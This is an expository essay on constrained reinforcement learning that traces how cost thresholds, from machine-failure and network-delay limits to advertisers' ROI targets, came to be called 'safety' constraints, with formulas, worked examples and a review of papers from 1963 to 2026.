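# How commercial resource limits came to be called safety in constrained reinforcement learning

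## Rewards, costs and thresholds

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) also requires the program to keep a second quantity, the cost, at or below a set threshold while it raises its score. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) as the prevalent mathematical framework for safe RL.

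The model does not specify what the cost measures, and researchers have used it to measure very different things. OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated tasks for testing safe RL, with the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. Early in training the arm may flail at random and could hit people working beside it, so a natural cost would count dangerous contacts. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same model to online advertising. Its program bids for advertising slots on behalf of businesses, each of which has set a target return on investment (ROI), the amount it wants to earn back per unit of money spent. The program tries to maximize the total payment from all the advertisers while keeping each one's average ROI above its target.

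Lin and colleagues, who work at Sun Yat-sen University and the Chinese delivery platform Meituan, call their threshold a "safety budget". Their introduction discusses advertising alongside autonomous driving, where the constraints concern speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. *Safe Online Bid Optimization with Return on Investment and Budget Constraints* (2022), by a different group, also uses "safe" for financial limits. The same inequality and the same word are therefore applied both to a robot arm that must not strike a worker and to a bidding program that must not miss a customer's financial target.

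### What the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment. For a drone that relays mobile-phone traffic, the state might include its position, its battery charge and the demand from users below. The agent then takes an action, such as flying north or raising its transmission power. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that rates the immediate result. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in each state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it learns by changing its policy to get better rewards.

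The agent maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over a whole run, or episode. Later rewards usually count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) illustrates the difference between reward and return with a low-battery drone hovering over a dense crowd of users. Staying brings more reward immediately, but leaving to recharge may bring more over the whole mission, in which case a well-trained agent should leave.

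*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the reward signal as what sets the agent's goal. The agent has no other goal, which is a problem when a designer wants two things at once. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training begins and has to guess what amount will produce tolerable driving. OpenAI points out that if the pay per trip is high enough, the agent may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. A CMDP lets the designer specify what counts as tolerable and has the algorithm set the fine.

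### The constrained model

A CMDP keeps the reward and adds a separate cost, a second number that the agent receives at each step. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

- $\pi$ is the policy, the one thing the algorithm is free to change.
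- $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$.
- $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $c(s,a)$ is the cost of doing so.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Some works use one value for rewards and another for costs.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the episodes that policy $\pi$ would produce, since chance enters both the environment and, often, the policy.
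- $d$ is the threshold.

The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return among all policies whose average total cost is at most $d$. A problem can have several costs, each with its own threshold.

People choose the reward, the cost function and the threshold, while the agent has to discover how the environment responds to its actions. The cost only has to be a number for every state and action. An engineer can set it to 1 when a spacecraft enters a crashed state and 0 otherwise. If a crash ends the episode, the expected total cost is the probability of a crash, ignoring discounting, and the threshold $d$ is the highest crash probability the engineer will accept. A minimum requirement can also be rewritten as an upper limit. For example, an advertiser who wants at least 3 in revenue for every 1 spent can require that three times the spending, minus the revenue, be at most zero.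 That difference is a sum over auctions, so it can serve as a total cost.

Someone other than the system's builder may choose $d$. In the advertising case, each advertiser sets a target and may change it from day to day, so Lin and colleagues want a program that adapts to a new threshold without retraining. Airspace regulation partly determines a drone's permitted altitude, one of the examples Kushwaha and colleagues give.

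What the threshold $d$ means also depends on what the cost measures. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets it to zero because, when the cost counts unsafe events, a threshold above zero "explicitly permits a certain level of unsafety". Zero would be an odd choice when the cost is an advertiser's spending, because a campaign that spends nothing shows no advertisements.

Many definitions attach the word "safety" to these symbols without first specifying what the cost measures. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call $c$ the "safety cost function" and the threshold the "safety threshold". *SGPC* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms when it calls $d$ "the safety threshold or the cost limit". *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses costs "to encode safety constraints", and according to *Cantelli Constrained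 Policy Optimization* (2026) the reward measures task performance while the cost "measures safety". Kushwaha and colleagues acknowledge a wider range, writing that a cost function usually corresponds to some notion of "'unsafe' behavior or resource usage".

The constraint in the formula applies to an average, which makes it weaker than it may look. If the threshold is one collision per trip, with no discounting, a car that grazes one bollard on every trip satisfies the constraint, and so does a car that has 99 clean trips and hits a hundred things on the next. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to the usual definition because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

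Some formulations are stricter than a limit on the average cost. Of the seven that Wachi and colleagues compare, one requires every episode to stay under the threshold with probability one, and another applies a limit at every step. Lin and colleagues aim for the per-episode version. The averaged version is still the usual one, partly because it gives the cost the same mathematical structure as the return. The average can stay under the threshold even when many episodes exceed it, so some researchers also report a violation rate, the share of episodes (or of customers) for which the cost exceeded its threshold.

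### A price for cost

The standard way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method. It turns the constrained problem back into an ordinary one by charging the agent for cost, at a price that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the combined objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed λ this is plain reinforcement learning with the reward $r-\lambda c$ in place of $r$. The algorithm alternates between two moves. It improves the policy at the current price, then compares the policy's average cost with the threshold and changes the price accordingly:

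$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where η is a small step size. If the cost is above the threshold the price goes up, and if there is slack it comes down, though never below zero. In OpenAI's version of the self-driving car, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate at the start, and training raises the fine until the car has no more incentive to exceed it.

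A case from Bista shows what the price does to a decision. A drone in a congested area has three options, and the cost is network delay. Compared with the drone's usual behaviour in that situation, flying to the busiest spot at high power adds 5.2 to the expected return and 1.4 to the expected cost. Hovering adds 2.8 and 0.2. Heading for the charger adds only 0.7 to the return but lowers the cost by 0.5. At a price of zero the busy spot wins easily. Once the price passes 2, hovering scores better than the busy spot, and past 3 the charger beats both. Bista sets the price at 4, which gives scores of −0.4, 2.0 and 2.7. (Bista's controller hovers all the same and holds the charger in reserve, so price is not the only consideration in that design.)

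The procedure works the same way whatever unit the cost is measured in. The multiplier converts collisions, milliseconds or lost revenue into reward at whatever rate brings the average cost down to the threshold. When the average is well below the threshold, the multiplier can fall to zero, and the objective then gives no incentive to reduce the cost further.

Bista warns that a penalty weight that adjusts too slowly lets the policy violate the constraint, while one that adjusts too sharply makes the policy overcautious. Violations can also occur during learning, before the penalty weight settles.

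*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group as the advertising work, describes a subtler problem. An agent can often improve even when its estimates of the return are badly wrong, if it ranks its options correctly. But its cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms, because the algorithm compares it with a fixed threshold. If the true cost is just under the threshold and the estimate is just over, the algorithm raises the penalty on cost when it should lower it. This problem can arise in any application of the method, and Wu and colleagues test their remedy on both simulated robots and advertising bids.

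### What a cost can stand for

Costs are easier to compare by what happens in the world when the total exceeds the threshold than by their units. Most published examples fall into four kinds.

| Kind of cost | Example | What an excess means | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Radiation or drug dose in a treatment plan | A patient suffers severe side effects | Kushwaha and colleagues |
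| Damage to equipment | Torque in the joints of a robot arm | The hardware may break for good | Kushwaha and colleagues |
| Resource limit | Communication load in a drone swarm | The swarm uses more bandwidth than it should | Kushwaha and colleagues |
| Business target | Shortfall against an advertiser's ROI target | A customer earns back less than it asked for | Lin and colleagues |

Wachi and colleagues count the training of language models among the applications of safe RL, where the harm to prevent is toxic or discriminatory text rather than physical injury.

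A single system can have several kinds of cost. Bista describes three drones that provide mobile coverage under four constraints: delay for the users who need the fastest connection must not exceed 6 milliseconds, batteries must not fall below 15 per cent, the drones must keep a minimum distance from one another, and radio interference must stay below a maximum. Each cost is 1 when the drones break the rule and 0 when they keep it, but Bista treats the four constraints differently. Collision avoidance is physical and has to hold at every moment, whereas a limit on delay may be statistical, a battery reserve may apply to the mission as a whole, and a limit on interference may come from a regulator. Bista recommends using a multiplier for average service quality and a separate filter that blocks any move likely to bring two drones too close.

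Some costs belong to more than one kind. An advertiser whose return falls short has lost real money through a program that the platform runs and rewards for increasing the payments it receives. The ROI target is a business figure for the platform, but missing it could be serious for a small firm. Kushwaha and colleagues list bankruptcy as a failure alongside a crashed spacecraft and a dead patient, and all three fit the same formula, with a cost of 1 when the failure occurs. They also mention stockouts, when a warehouse runs out of goods. Running out of insulin is more dangerous than running out of shampoo, but the cost function may be the same. A drone's low battery is a resource problem, but it becomes a safety problem when the drone is above a crowd.

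The shared model is attractive because an algorithm that can hold one total under a threshold may be able to hold another, and researchers who work on robots, networks and auctions can borrow from each other. How well an algorithm transfers between these uses is partly an empirical question. A low violation rate in advertising auctions might be good evidence, or hardly any, that the same algorithm will behave safely near people. Calling all of this work "safe" may also hide from readers, and perhaps from funders, which kind of cost a result concerns, and benchmarks and conferences may reward work for using the word. Safety engineers have an older definition of loss, which may not include a missed sales target. Another question is how a model that accepts any kind of cost came to be called "safe".

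## How constrained decision models came to be called safe, up to 2019

For decades, engineers used constrained models to limit failures, delays and queues, mostly without describing this as safety. The researchers who later wrote about "safe" learning did not agree on a model, and some of them counted bankruptcy as a danger, along with helicopter crashes. Advertisers and network operators therefore did not simply borrow the word "safe" from people concerned with robots and patients.

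### Worn machines and full queues

Some early constrained decision models concern machines that wear out. In *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, Derman (1963) considered a system that an operator inspects at regular intervals, assigning it to one of a finite number of states and then deciding on maintenance or replacement. Derman sought the decision rule that maximizes the average time between replacements while keeping the probabilities of replacing the system from certain "undesirable states" within prescribed limits. In CMDP terms, time in service is the reward and ending up in an undesirable state is the cost.

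Other work in the same journal, *Management Science*, followed the same plan. *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment* puts a bound on the probability that equipment fails while in service. If the equipment ages, the best rule is to replace it once wear reaches a certain level, with some randomness in the decision, and linear programming can find that rule. Beja (1969), in *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, gave a reason for preferring a limit to a price. Nobody in Beja's problem knows the exact cost of a failure, only that it is orders of magnitude higher than the cost of a replacement. The operator therefore maximises the time between replacements and puts a bound on the "average hazard". (Hazard here is probably the reliability engineer's term for the chance of failure at a given time, and not a dangerous condition.)

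These bounds are closer to safety than a limit on delay is, because a failing machine can injure someone. Constrained models therefore did not begin purely as a way of rationing resources. But none of the three abstracts mentions injury, and Beja compares failure with replacement only by cost.

In the 1980s researchers applied the same structure to computer networks. In *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, Lazar (1983) considered networks in which a heavier load raises both the average throughput (the amount of data that gets through) and the average delay. The operator wants to maximize throughput while keeping the average delay under a bound. Lazar showed that the operator can achieve this with a "window", a limit on how many messages a sender may have in transit before it must wait.

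Ma and Makowski (1987), in *Optimality results for a simple flow control problem*, posed a similar problem with a bound on the average size of a queue, and already called it a constrained Markov decision process. Their best policy "saturates the constraint", meaning that the average queue is as long as the bound allows. That is sensible for a queue, where unused room is wasted capacity. But if the bound were on injuries, the same formula could rate a policy as optimal even if it caused as many injuries as the bound allowed.

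The general theory dates from the same years. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied a system that earns a reward and incurs a cost at every step, with a hard limit on the long-run average cost. They subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward, as in today's Lagrangian method. They proved that if any policy can meet the constraint, there is an optimal policy that either follows one fixed rule or tosses a biased coin at each step to choose between two. One rule may keep the average cost below the limit while the other exceeds it, and the right mixture meets the limit exactly. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, note that with a single constraint the two rules need to differ in only one state.

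In 1985, Beutler and Ross listed system crashes, subsystem throughput and the resources of a specialised component as examples of things to limit. So engineers could already list failures and resources together, much as Lin and colleagues put advertising beside autonomous driving in 2023.

Most of the network problems involved sharing a scarce resource. Zadorojniy and Shwartz write that constrained models arise "in relation to resource-sharing systems", such as networks that carry voice, files and video together. In their example, the operator minimises delay while limiting transmission power. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2022) trace the network applications back to Lazar and others in *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a battery-operated transmitter minimises its power use while keeping the average queue of waiting data below a threshold. Either quantity can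 be the objective, depending on what the operator has promised or is short of.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs, which became the standard reference, belongs to this tradition. Its subject is a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, a low probability of losing data and high throughput. The controller optimises one and keeps the others within limits. An early chapter applies the theory to flow and service control in a single-server queue. No chapter title mentions safety, harm or hazards.

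Altman's 2002 survey, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes where such limits came from in practice. In Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) networks, then a rival to the internet's design, a user's session could make a contract with the network, which guaranteed bounds on delay, loss and throughput as long as the user sent no more traffic than agreed. The ordinary internet offered only best-effort service. A threshold in this setting is a term of service, much like the ROI target that an advertiser gives to a bidding platform.

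There was also little need to call these models "safe" because a computer can work out the best policy before anyone uses it, provided the operator knows how the system responds to each action. Singh and colleagues point out that network operators seldom know this and have to learn it. A program that learns by trial and error has to try actions without knowing their results, and some of those actions may break things.

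### Turbines, helicopters and bankruptcies

Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues at the engineering company Siemens wanted an agent that could explore an industrial plant's behaviour without wrecking the plant. Their paper, *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), describes safety as avoiding states or transitions that "can lead to damage". But its formal definition is based on reward. A transition from one state to the next is "fatal" if its reward falls below a number called the "safety threshold".

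A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee that the agent will avoid a fatal transition from there. It is critical if the agent can still avoid one but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. To stay safe, the agent needs a safety function, which estimates the lowest reward that would follow an action, and a backup policy, which returns the agent to familiar, safe states when it strays. A plant's existing controller can serve as the backup policy, "provided this controller acts safely".

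Hans and colleagues tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. More fuel gives more power, but at high output the combustion chamber starts to hum, and heavy humming can damage the turbine. With fuel $f$ between 0 and 1 and humming $h$ from 0 upwards, the reward after each step is

$$r = 4f^2-\left(\frac{h-f/5}{5}\right)^2,$$

and a transition is fatal when $r$ drops below −1. The first term pays for power and the second penalises humming. Both experiments avoided fatal transitions, and the data they gathered produced policies with average rewards between 1.132 and 1.166, where 1.166 is the best possible.

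The formula combines power and damage into a single number, so more power can offset more damage. With the fuel at 0.5, a transition becomes fatal once the humming passes about 7.2. With the fuel at 0.9, the limit rises to about 10.5, although the turbine is no sturdier. A working safety function would still steer the agent away from the second case, because humming that high would grow by at least 70 per cent at the next step, even if the agent cut the fuel, and that step would be fatal. "Unsafe" was meant to refer to physical damage, but it was measured by a low score.

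In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández 2014; first appeared in 2012), Javier García and Fernando Fernández of the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid applied the idea of danger more widely. They tested an algorithm on four tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a company. The algorithm was meant to limit car crashes, fallen poles, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies while it learned. Their introduction also mentions investment portfolios, where an analyst wants profit without the risk of considerable losses.

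García and Fernández follow earlier work by Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki in speaking of "error states", which end the episode with "damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or any external entities". Bankruptcy fits this definition if damage includes financial damage, but a fallen pole hardly does, because pole-balancing is a standard control exercise in which the fall injures no one.

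Their algorithm starts from a baseline policy that is safe but not very good. It copies the baseline by storing pairs of states and actions, then adds small random changes to the actions in the hope of finding better ones. With no random changes the helicopter never crashes and never improves, and with large ones it may learn more but is likelier to crash. To decide when it has gone too far, the agent uses a risk function:

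$$\varrho(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the nearest stored state is closer than } \theta,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the risk is 1, the agent goes back to the baseline behaviour until it reaches familiar states. The risk function measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how bad an error would be or who would suffer from it, so it applies to a company as readily as to a helicopter.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined safe RL broadly as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". Because of the "and/or", a program that keeps its performance reasonable qualifies even if it has no safety constraint. They also wrote that safety, or its opposite, risk, "does not necessarily refer to physical issues".

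García and Fernández took a fair amount of their material from economics and finance. They illustrate risk-sensitive learning with a firm that gives up some expected profit to avoid bankruptcy. They include Harry Markowitz's 1952 criterion for investors, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, and value-at-risk, a measure from financial engineering. They also cite a 2003 method that computes bids for risk-averse companies in auctions. As they defined the field, safe RL therefore included automated bidding eight years before Lin and colleagues gave their advertisers a "safety budget".

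Constraints have a modest place in García and Fernández's survey, which divides the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. The constrained criterion is one of four ways to change what the agent optimises. Its general formula limits "a function related with the return", and several of the survey's examples limit the return itself or its variance. Another example requires ergodicity, meaning that the agent can always get back to where it came from, which a helicopter cannot do after a crash. Under the same heading, García and Fernández include a very different case, a tax collection system with legal, business and resource constraints that Naoki Abe and colleagues deployed at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance.

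García and Fernández call the approach "particularly suitable for risky domains", but they also warn that the right threshold is hard to choose and that these methods do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. They add that a limit on the return or its variance is "not suitable for most risk domains".

### Safe as no worse than before

One constraint in the survey gives "safe" a meaning with obvious appeal to a business. It requires the expected return to stay above a minimum:

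$$\mathbb{E}(R)\ge\alpha.$$

García and Fernández recommend the constraint $\mathbb{E}(R)\ge\alpha$ when somebody already has a reasonably good policy and wants to improve it by exploration, but cannot let the expected return fall below a "safety margin". Suppose an online shop earns 100,000 a month with its current pricing rule, and the owner will accept a 5 per cent loss while a program experiments. Then α is 95,000, and a new rule is safe if its expected monthly earnings are at least that much. A looser version, $P(\mathbb{E}(R)\ge\alpha)\ge 1-\varepsilon$, allows for uncertainty about the expected return. With ε at 0.05, the owner has to be at least 95 per cent sure that the new rule's expected earnings are 95,000 or more.

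This definition has no separate cost. The shop protects the same quantity it is trying to increase, and its past performance sets the standard. If the old pricing rule exploited vulnerable customers, a new rule that exploits them just as badly and earns as much counts as safe, while one that stops exploiting them and earns 10 per cent less counts as unsafe. The definition may still be very useful to the owner, who has good reason to fear a program that experiments with the firm's income, but it has no necessary connection with harm to anyone else.

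This also differs from how García and Fernández used a baseline in their 2012 algorithm, although the vocabulary is almost the same. Their baseline policy had to keep the helicopter in the air, and the agent fell back on it in unfamiliar states. Hans and colleagues likewise accepted an existing controller as a backup only if it acted safely. A baseline that only sets a minimum return doesn't have to be checked for safety in any other respect.

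### The case for constraints in 2019

In the late 2010s researchers began to train large neural networks under constraints. Joshua Achiam and colleagues published Constrained Policy Optimization in 2017, and Yinlam Chow and colleagues followed with methods of their own in 2018 and 2019. They had no common yardstick. According to Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2019 paper behind OpenAI's Safety Gym, both groups looked at learning curves for the expected cost and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes above the threshold. (The 2019 experiments favoured plain Lagrangian methods, close relatives of what Beutler and Ross had done in 1985, over Achiam's newer algorithm.)

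Ray and colleagues proposed to make constrained RL the standard way of stating safety requirements. By then they could call the CMDP the "de-facto standard" for describing which policies satisfy a constraint, citing Altman. In one sentence of their review of earlier work, they cite Hans and colleagues for a definition of safety in which people label some states unsafe and the agent must never enter them, and add that this approach is "often connected to constraints", citing Altman. Neither citation fits exactly, because Hans and colleagues defined fatal transitions by their reward, and Altman's book is mainly about the control of queues and networks. Researchers writing after these two works but before Ray and colleagues seem to have connected the two literatures.

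Their review shows little agreement about what safety meant. The table gives five of the definitions they list and what each would imply for a firm that loses money.

| An agent is safe if … | Would a business loss be unsafe? |
|---|---|
| it never enters a state that people have labelled unsafe | Yes, if someone labels it so |
| it acts in accordance with human preferences | Yes, if the people concerned object to it |
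| it can return to any state it has visited | Only if the firm cannot recover, as in a bankruptcy |
| it avoids outcomes with high variance | Yes, if the loss comes from erratic results |
| its return never gets worse during learning | Yes, whenever the return is money |

Ray and colleagues argued that making a system safe means reducing or avoiding harm, "broadly defined". In practice, this means avoiding hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm, by restricting what the system does and which states it enters. They cited textbooks and standards from safety engineering. Their examples, which included no sales targets or advertising budgets, were robots that injure people, power-grid controllers that damage infrastructure, programs that give false answers about medical emergencies, and recommender systems that show people psychologically harmful or extremist content.

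Ray and colleagues next separate safety requirements from the task, because they see two problems with putting a penalty for hazards into the reward. The first is that the size of the penalty has to be guessed, as with the self-driving car's fines, and too severe a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. The second is that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't ensure that the agent behaves safely during training. Beja's operator had the first problem in 1969, when the cost of a failure was large but unknown, and solved it the same way, by setting a limit.

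Constraints are supposed to spare the designer from guessing the penalty and to keep behaviour safe during training. They do remove the guess, but safety during training also requires an algorithm that satisfies the constraint while it is still learning. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the CMDP framework does not specify how to do this, so their claim about training is better read as a statement of what a solution should achieve.

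Ray and colleagues give another reason to prefer constraints to multi-objective learning, which also keeps several quantities separate but has no standard threshold. They say that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a minimum distance from a wall, but less so for injuries, where every one avoided is an improvement. The description arguably fits a resource limit best, since an advertiser usually gains nothing by leaving money unspent. Ray and colleagues do not apply the idea strictly, because when two agents both satisfy the constraint and earn equal returns, they prefer the one whose cost was lower over the whole of training.

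Because they separate the task from safety, they reject much of the earlier literature. They consider it inadequate to define safety through a single fixed reward, whether by requiring the return to improve steadily, limiting its variance, keeping it above a minimum or applying a risk measure to it. Such definitions, they write, "inappropriately conflate task performance specifications and safety specifications". Their objection rules out the online shop's minimum return as a definition of safety. It also applies to the gas turbine, where extra power could make up for extra humming.

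The rejection may be slightly too sweeping. If the reward includes a large enough penalty for crashes, an agent with a high return cannot have crashed often, a point García and Fernández made about the winner of a helicopter control competition. But how well a high return indicates safety then depends on the size of the penalty, which still has to be chosen.

Ray and colleagues also reject ergodicity as a general definition of safety, because it forbids good irreversible actions, such as baking bread, along with bad ones. They accept it as a rule of thumb for some robots.

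### Whether constraints only move the problem

Many researchers who worried about advanced AI doubted that constraints would help much. They were mainly concerned with alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. A reward function that looks right can still lead to bad behaviour if it leaves something out. A constrained agent needs a reward function and, usually, one or more cost functions, and people can get the cost functions wrong too. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constrained RL may be "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

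At the time, much of the research on alignment tried to avoid hand-written safety rules. Some researchers inferred what people want from their choices between examples of behaviour, and others discouraged agents from causing side effects. They expected hand-written rules to fail by omitting some dangerous behaviour or accidentally encouraging it.

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from human data, because a method that learns a reward function from such data can also learn a cost function. They also conjecture that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and agents more reliable at meeting them. They regard this separation as useful structure, and learning algorithms generally need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure. The separation may also help when the task changes. A reward function for assembling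 widgets may be of little use for assembling doodads, but a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever the robot is building.

This argument is a reasonable reply to the charge that constraints are useless, but a weaker one to the charge that they leave the main difficulty in place. Someone still has to supply the examples from which the agent learns what to avoid, and a cost function that misses a kind of harm gives no protection against it. The claims about easier learning and greater reliability are conjectures that the paper's experiments do not test, because the experiments use hand-written cost functions.

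The argument about transfer also depends on what the cost measures. Striking a human is bad in every task. Spending might similarly be worth tracking in every advertising campaign. A return-on-investment target is harder to separate from the task, because a good return is a large part of what the advertiser wants from the campaign. Making the target a constraint separates it from the reward in the formula, but both still measure commercial performance.

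### What was borrowed

Network engineers were using models with constraints on delay and throughput long before 2019, and safe RL researchers adopted those models, so commerce did not simply take the word "safety" from the study of harm. García and Fernández had already included business in safe RL by 2012. Bankruptcy is an extreme case, because it ends a company much as a crash ends a flight, and a month of disappointing advertising returns usually doesn't. But their 2015 survey also covered a minimum return and a tax office's resource constraints, which are ordinary business limits.

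Ray and colleagues base their case for calling a constraint a safety requirement on harm, but the mathematics they recommend does not require it. They say that cost functions can express a vast range of constraints on behaviour. An author who limits an advertiser's losses can therefore adopt the CMDP, the separate cost and the word "safety" even if those losses are not the kind of harm that made the word appropriate. The same author could instead appeal to the 2015 definition, under which reasonable performance is enough, and would then be using the word in an established sense.

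A few papers and surveys can show that the broad sense of "safe" existed before 2019, but not how common it was. García and Fernández wrote both of the texts that most plainly treat bankruptcy as a danger, and other researchers may have found the example strange.

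## How papers since 2020 name budgets and hazards

In recent years, researchers who limit a cost have called their methods safe, constrained, budgeted or efficient, while using much the same mathematics. The comparison below covers 15 works: five surveys, a textbook, a paper on learning safety rules from labelled examples, three papers on advertising, marketing and deliveries, and five on language models. Thirteen date from 2021 or later. The other two, from 2018 and 2019, are early examples of a commercial budget in this kind of model.

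The papers in this sample were hand-picked for variety in what the cost measures. They can show that authors with similar problems use different words, which makes the label a choice, but not how common each choice is or why anyone made it. The labels come from titles, introductions and definitions, so an author listed under "constrained" may still write "safe" elsewhere. The language-model papers come from searches for limits on tokens, tool calls and spending. None of the searches was for papers that call such limits safety constraints, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many of those exist.

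Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, chose their papers more systematically. They searched six digital libraries for work from January 2017 to August 2022, found 418 papers and kept the 72 that met their published criteria. Their search terms were "safe reinforcement learning", "safe RL", and reinforcement learning combined with risk sensitivity or risk management. These terms are a good way to find what researchers call safety, but they would probably miss papers that describe a spending limit as a budget. A survey could count both kinds of paper by selecting them by their mathematics, for instance by taking every paper that cites Altman's book on CMDPs and recording the term used for the cost.

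### Safety and resources as separate uses

Some papers treat safety and resource limits as separate uses of constraints. Liu, Halev and Liu, in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, a survey for the 2021 IJCAI conference on artificial intelligence, write that constraints may serve "to ensure safety or limit resource consumption". Their resource examples are a robot with limited energy or time and a shared phone plan whose members may exceed their allotted portions only a limited number of times. Their safety examples are a self-driving car that must not cause an accident and a drone that should fly fast and far without damage.

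Liu and colleagues also give the two uses different kinds of constraint. They put energy and overuse under cumulative constraints, which limit a total or an average, and accidents and damage under instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. This makes sense because a robot that uses too much energy now can use less later, whereas a car cannot make up for a crash by driving carefully afterwards. But readers cannot tell from a constraint's form whether it protects anyone, because some instantaneous constraints limit the use of resources such as computing or storage capacity. A disk, for example, can never hold more than its capacity.

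Even in this survey, safety language turns up in a resource problem. Liu and colleagues describe a technique called a safety layer, which sits at the end of the policy's neural network and replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one. It can restrict the movements of a robot arm, for example. When the task is to divide a resource among several users, the shares have to add up to one, and the layer can ensure this with the softmax function,

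$$a'_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}},$$

which turns any list of numbers into positive shares of a whole. Raw outputs of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Liu and colleagues call this a "softmax safety layer", although all it prevents is an allocation that doesn't add up. An author can pick up the word along with the technique, without holding any view about safety.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, start with a similar distinction, writing that a CMDP can express secondary objectives such as "safety, risk, resource budget", but then drop it and speak of safety constraints and a safety budget. Their method is for cases where nobody can write down the cost function or the threshold. Instead, someone labels whole episodes as safe or unsafe, and a model uses the labels to estimate which steps made an episode unsafe. It gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the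 product of the scores is the estimated probability that the episode is safe. If three steps score 1, 0.9 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.45, and the last step lowers it most. The agent must keep the proportion of safe episodes at or above a chosen level, which is 0.9 in the experiments.

In those experiments, a script labels each episode by adding up its true cost and comparing the total with a limit hidden from the agent. "Safe" therefore means that the total is within the limit, whatever the cost measures.

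Because no score can exceed 1, the estimated probability of safety can only stay the same or fall as an episode goes on. Low and Kumar defend this by arguing that in most safety-critical settings, later actions cannot undo an unsafe one. This is true of a crash, and also of a spending limit, since an advertiser cannot recover money already spent. But it is false of a return-on-investment target, because good auctions in the afternoon can make up for bad ones in the morning. Calling a constraint a safety constraint can therefore imply that violations are permanent, and anyone who borrowed the method for a business target would need to check that assumption first.

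### Surveys that make every cost a safety cost

Other general works present the CMDP as a model of safety from the start. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) opens with five definitions of safety, including the Oxford dictionary's, which concerns protection from "danger, risk, or injury". Its motivating examples are robots that might hurt people, recommender systems that might spread false or racially discriminatory information, and self-driving cars. It then says that safe RL methods involve "optimizing cost objectives", among other things, and calls cost "one way of encoding safety".

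Gu and colleagues list video compression and vehicle scheduling as applications of safe RL, alongside autonomous driving and robotics. The usual limit in video compression is on the amount of data, and exceeding it does not injure anyone. This application hardly fits the dictionary definition, but it fits "optimizing cost objectives" very well. Readers who remember the injured people from the introduction may not notice that the meaning of safety has changed.

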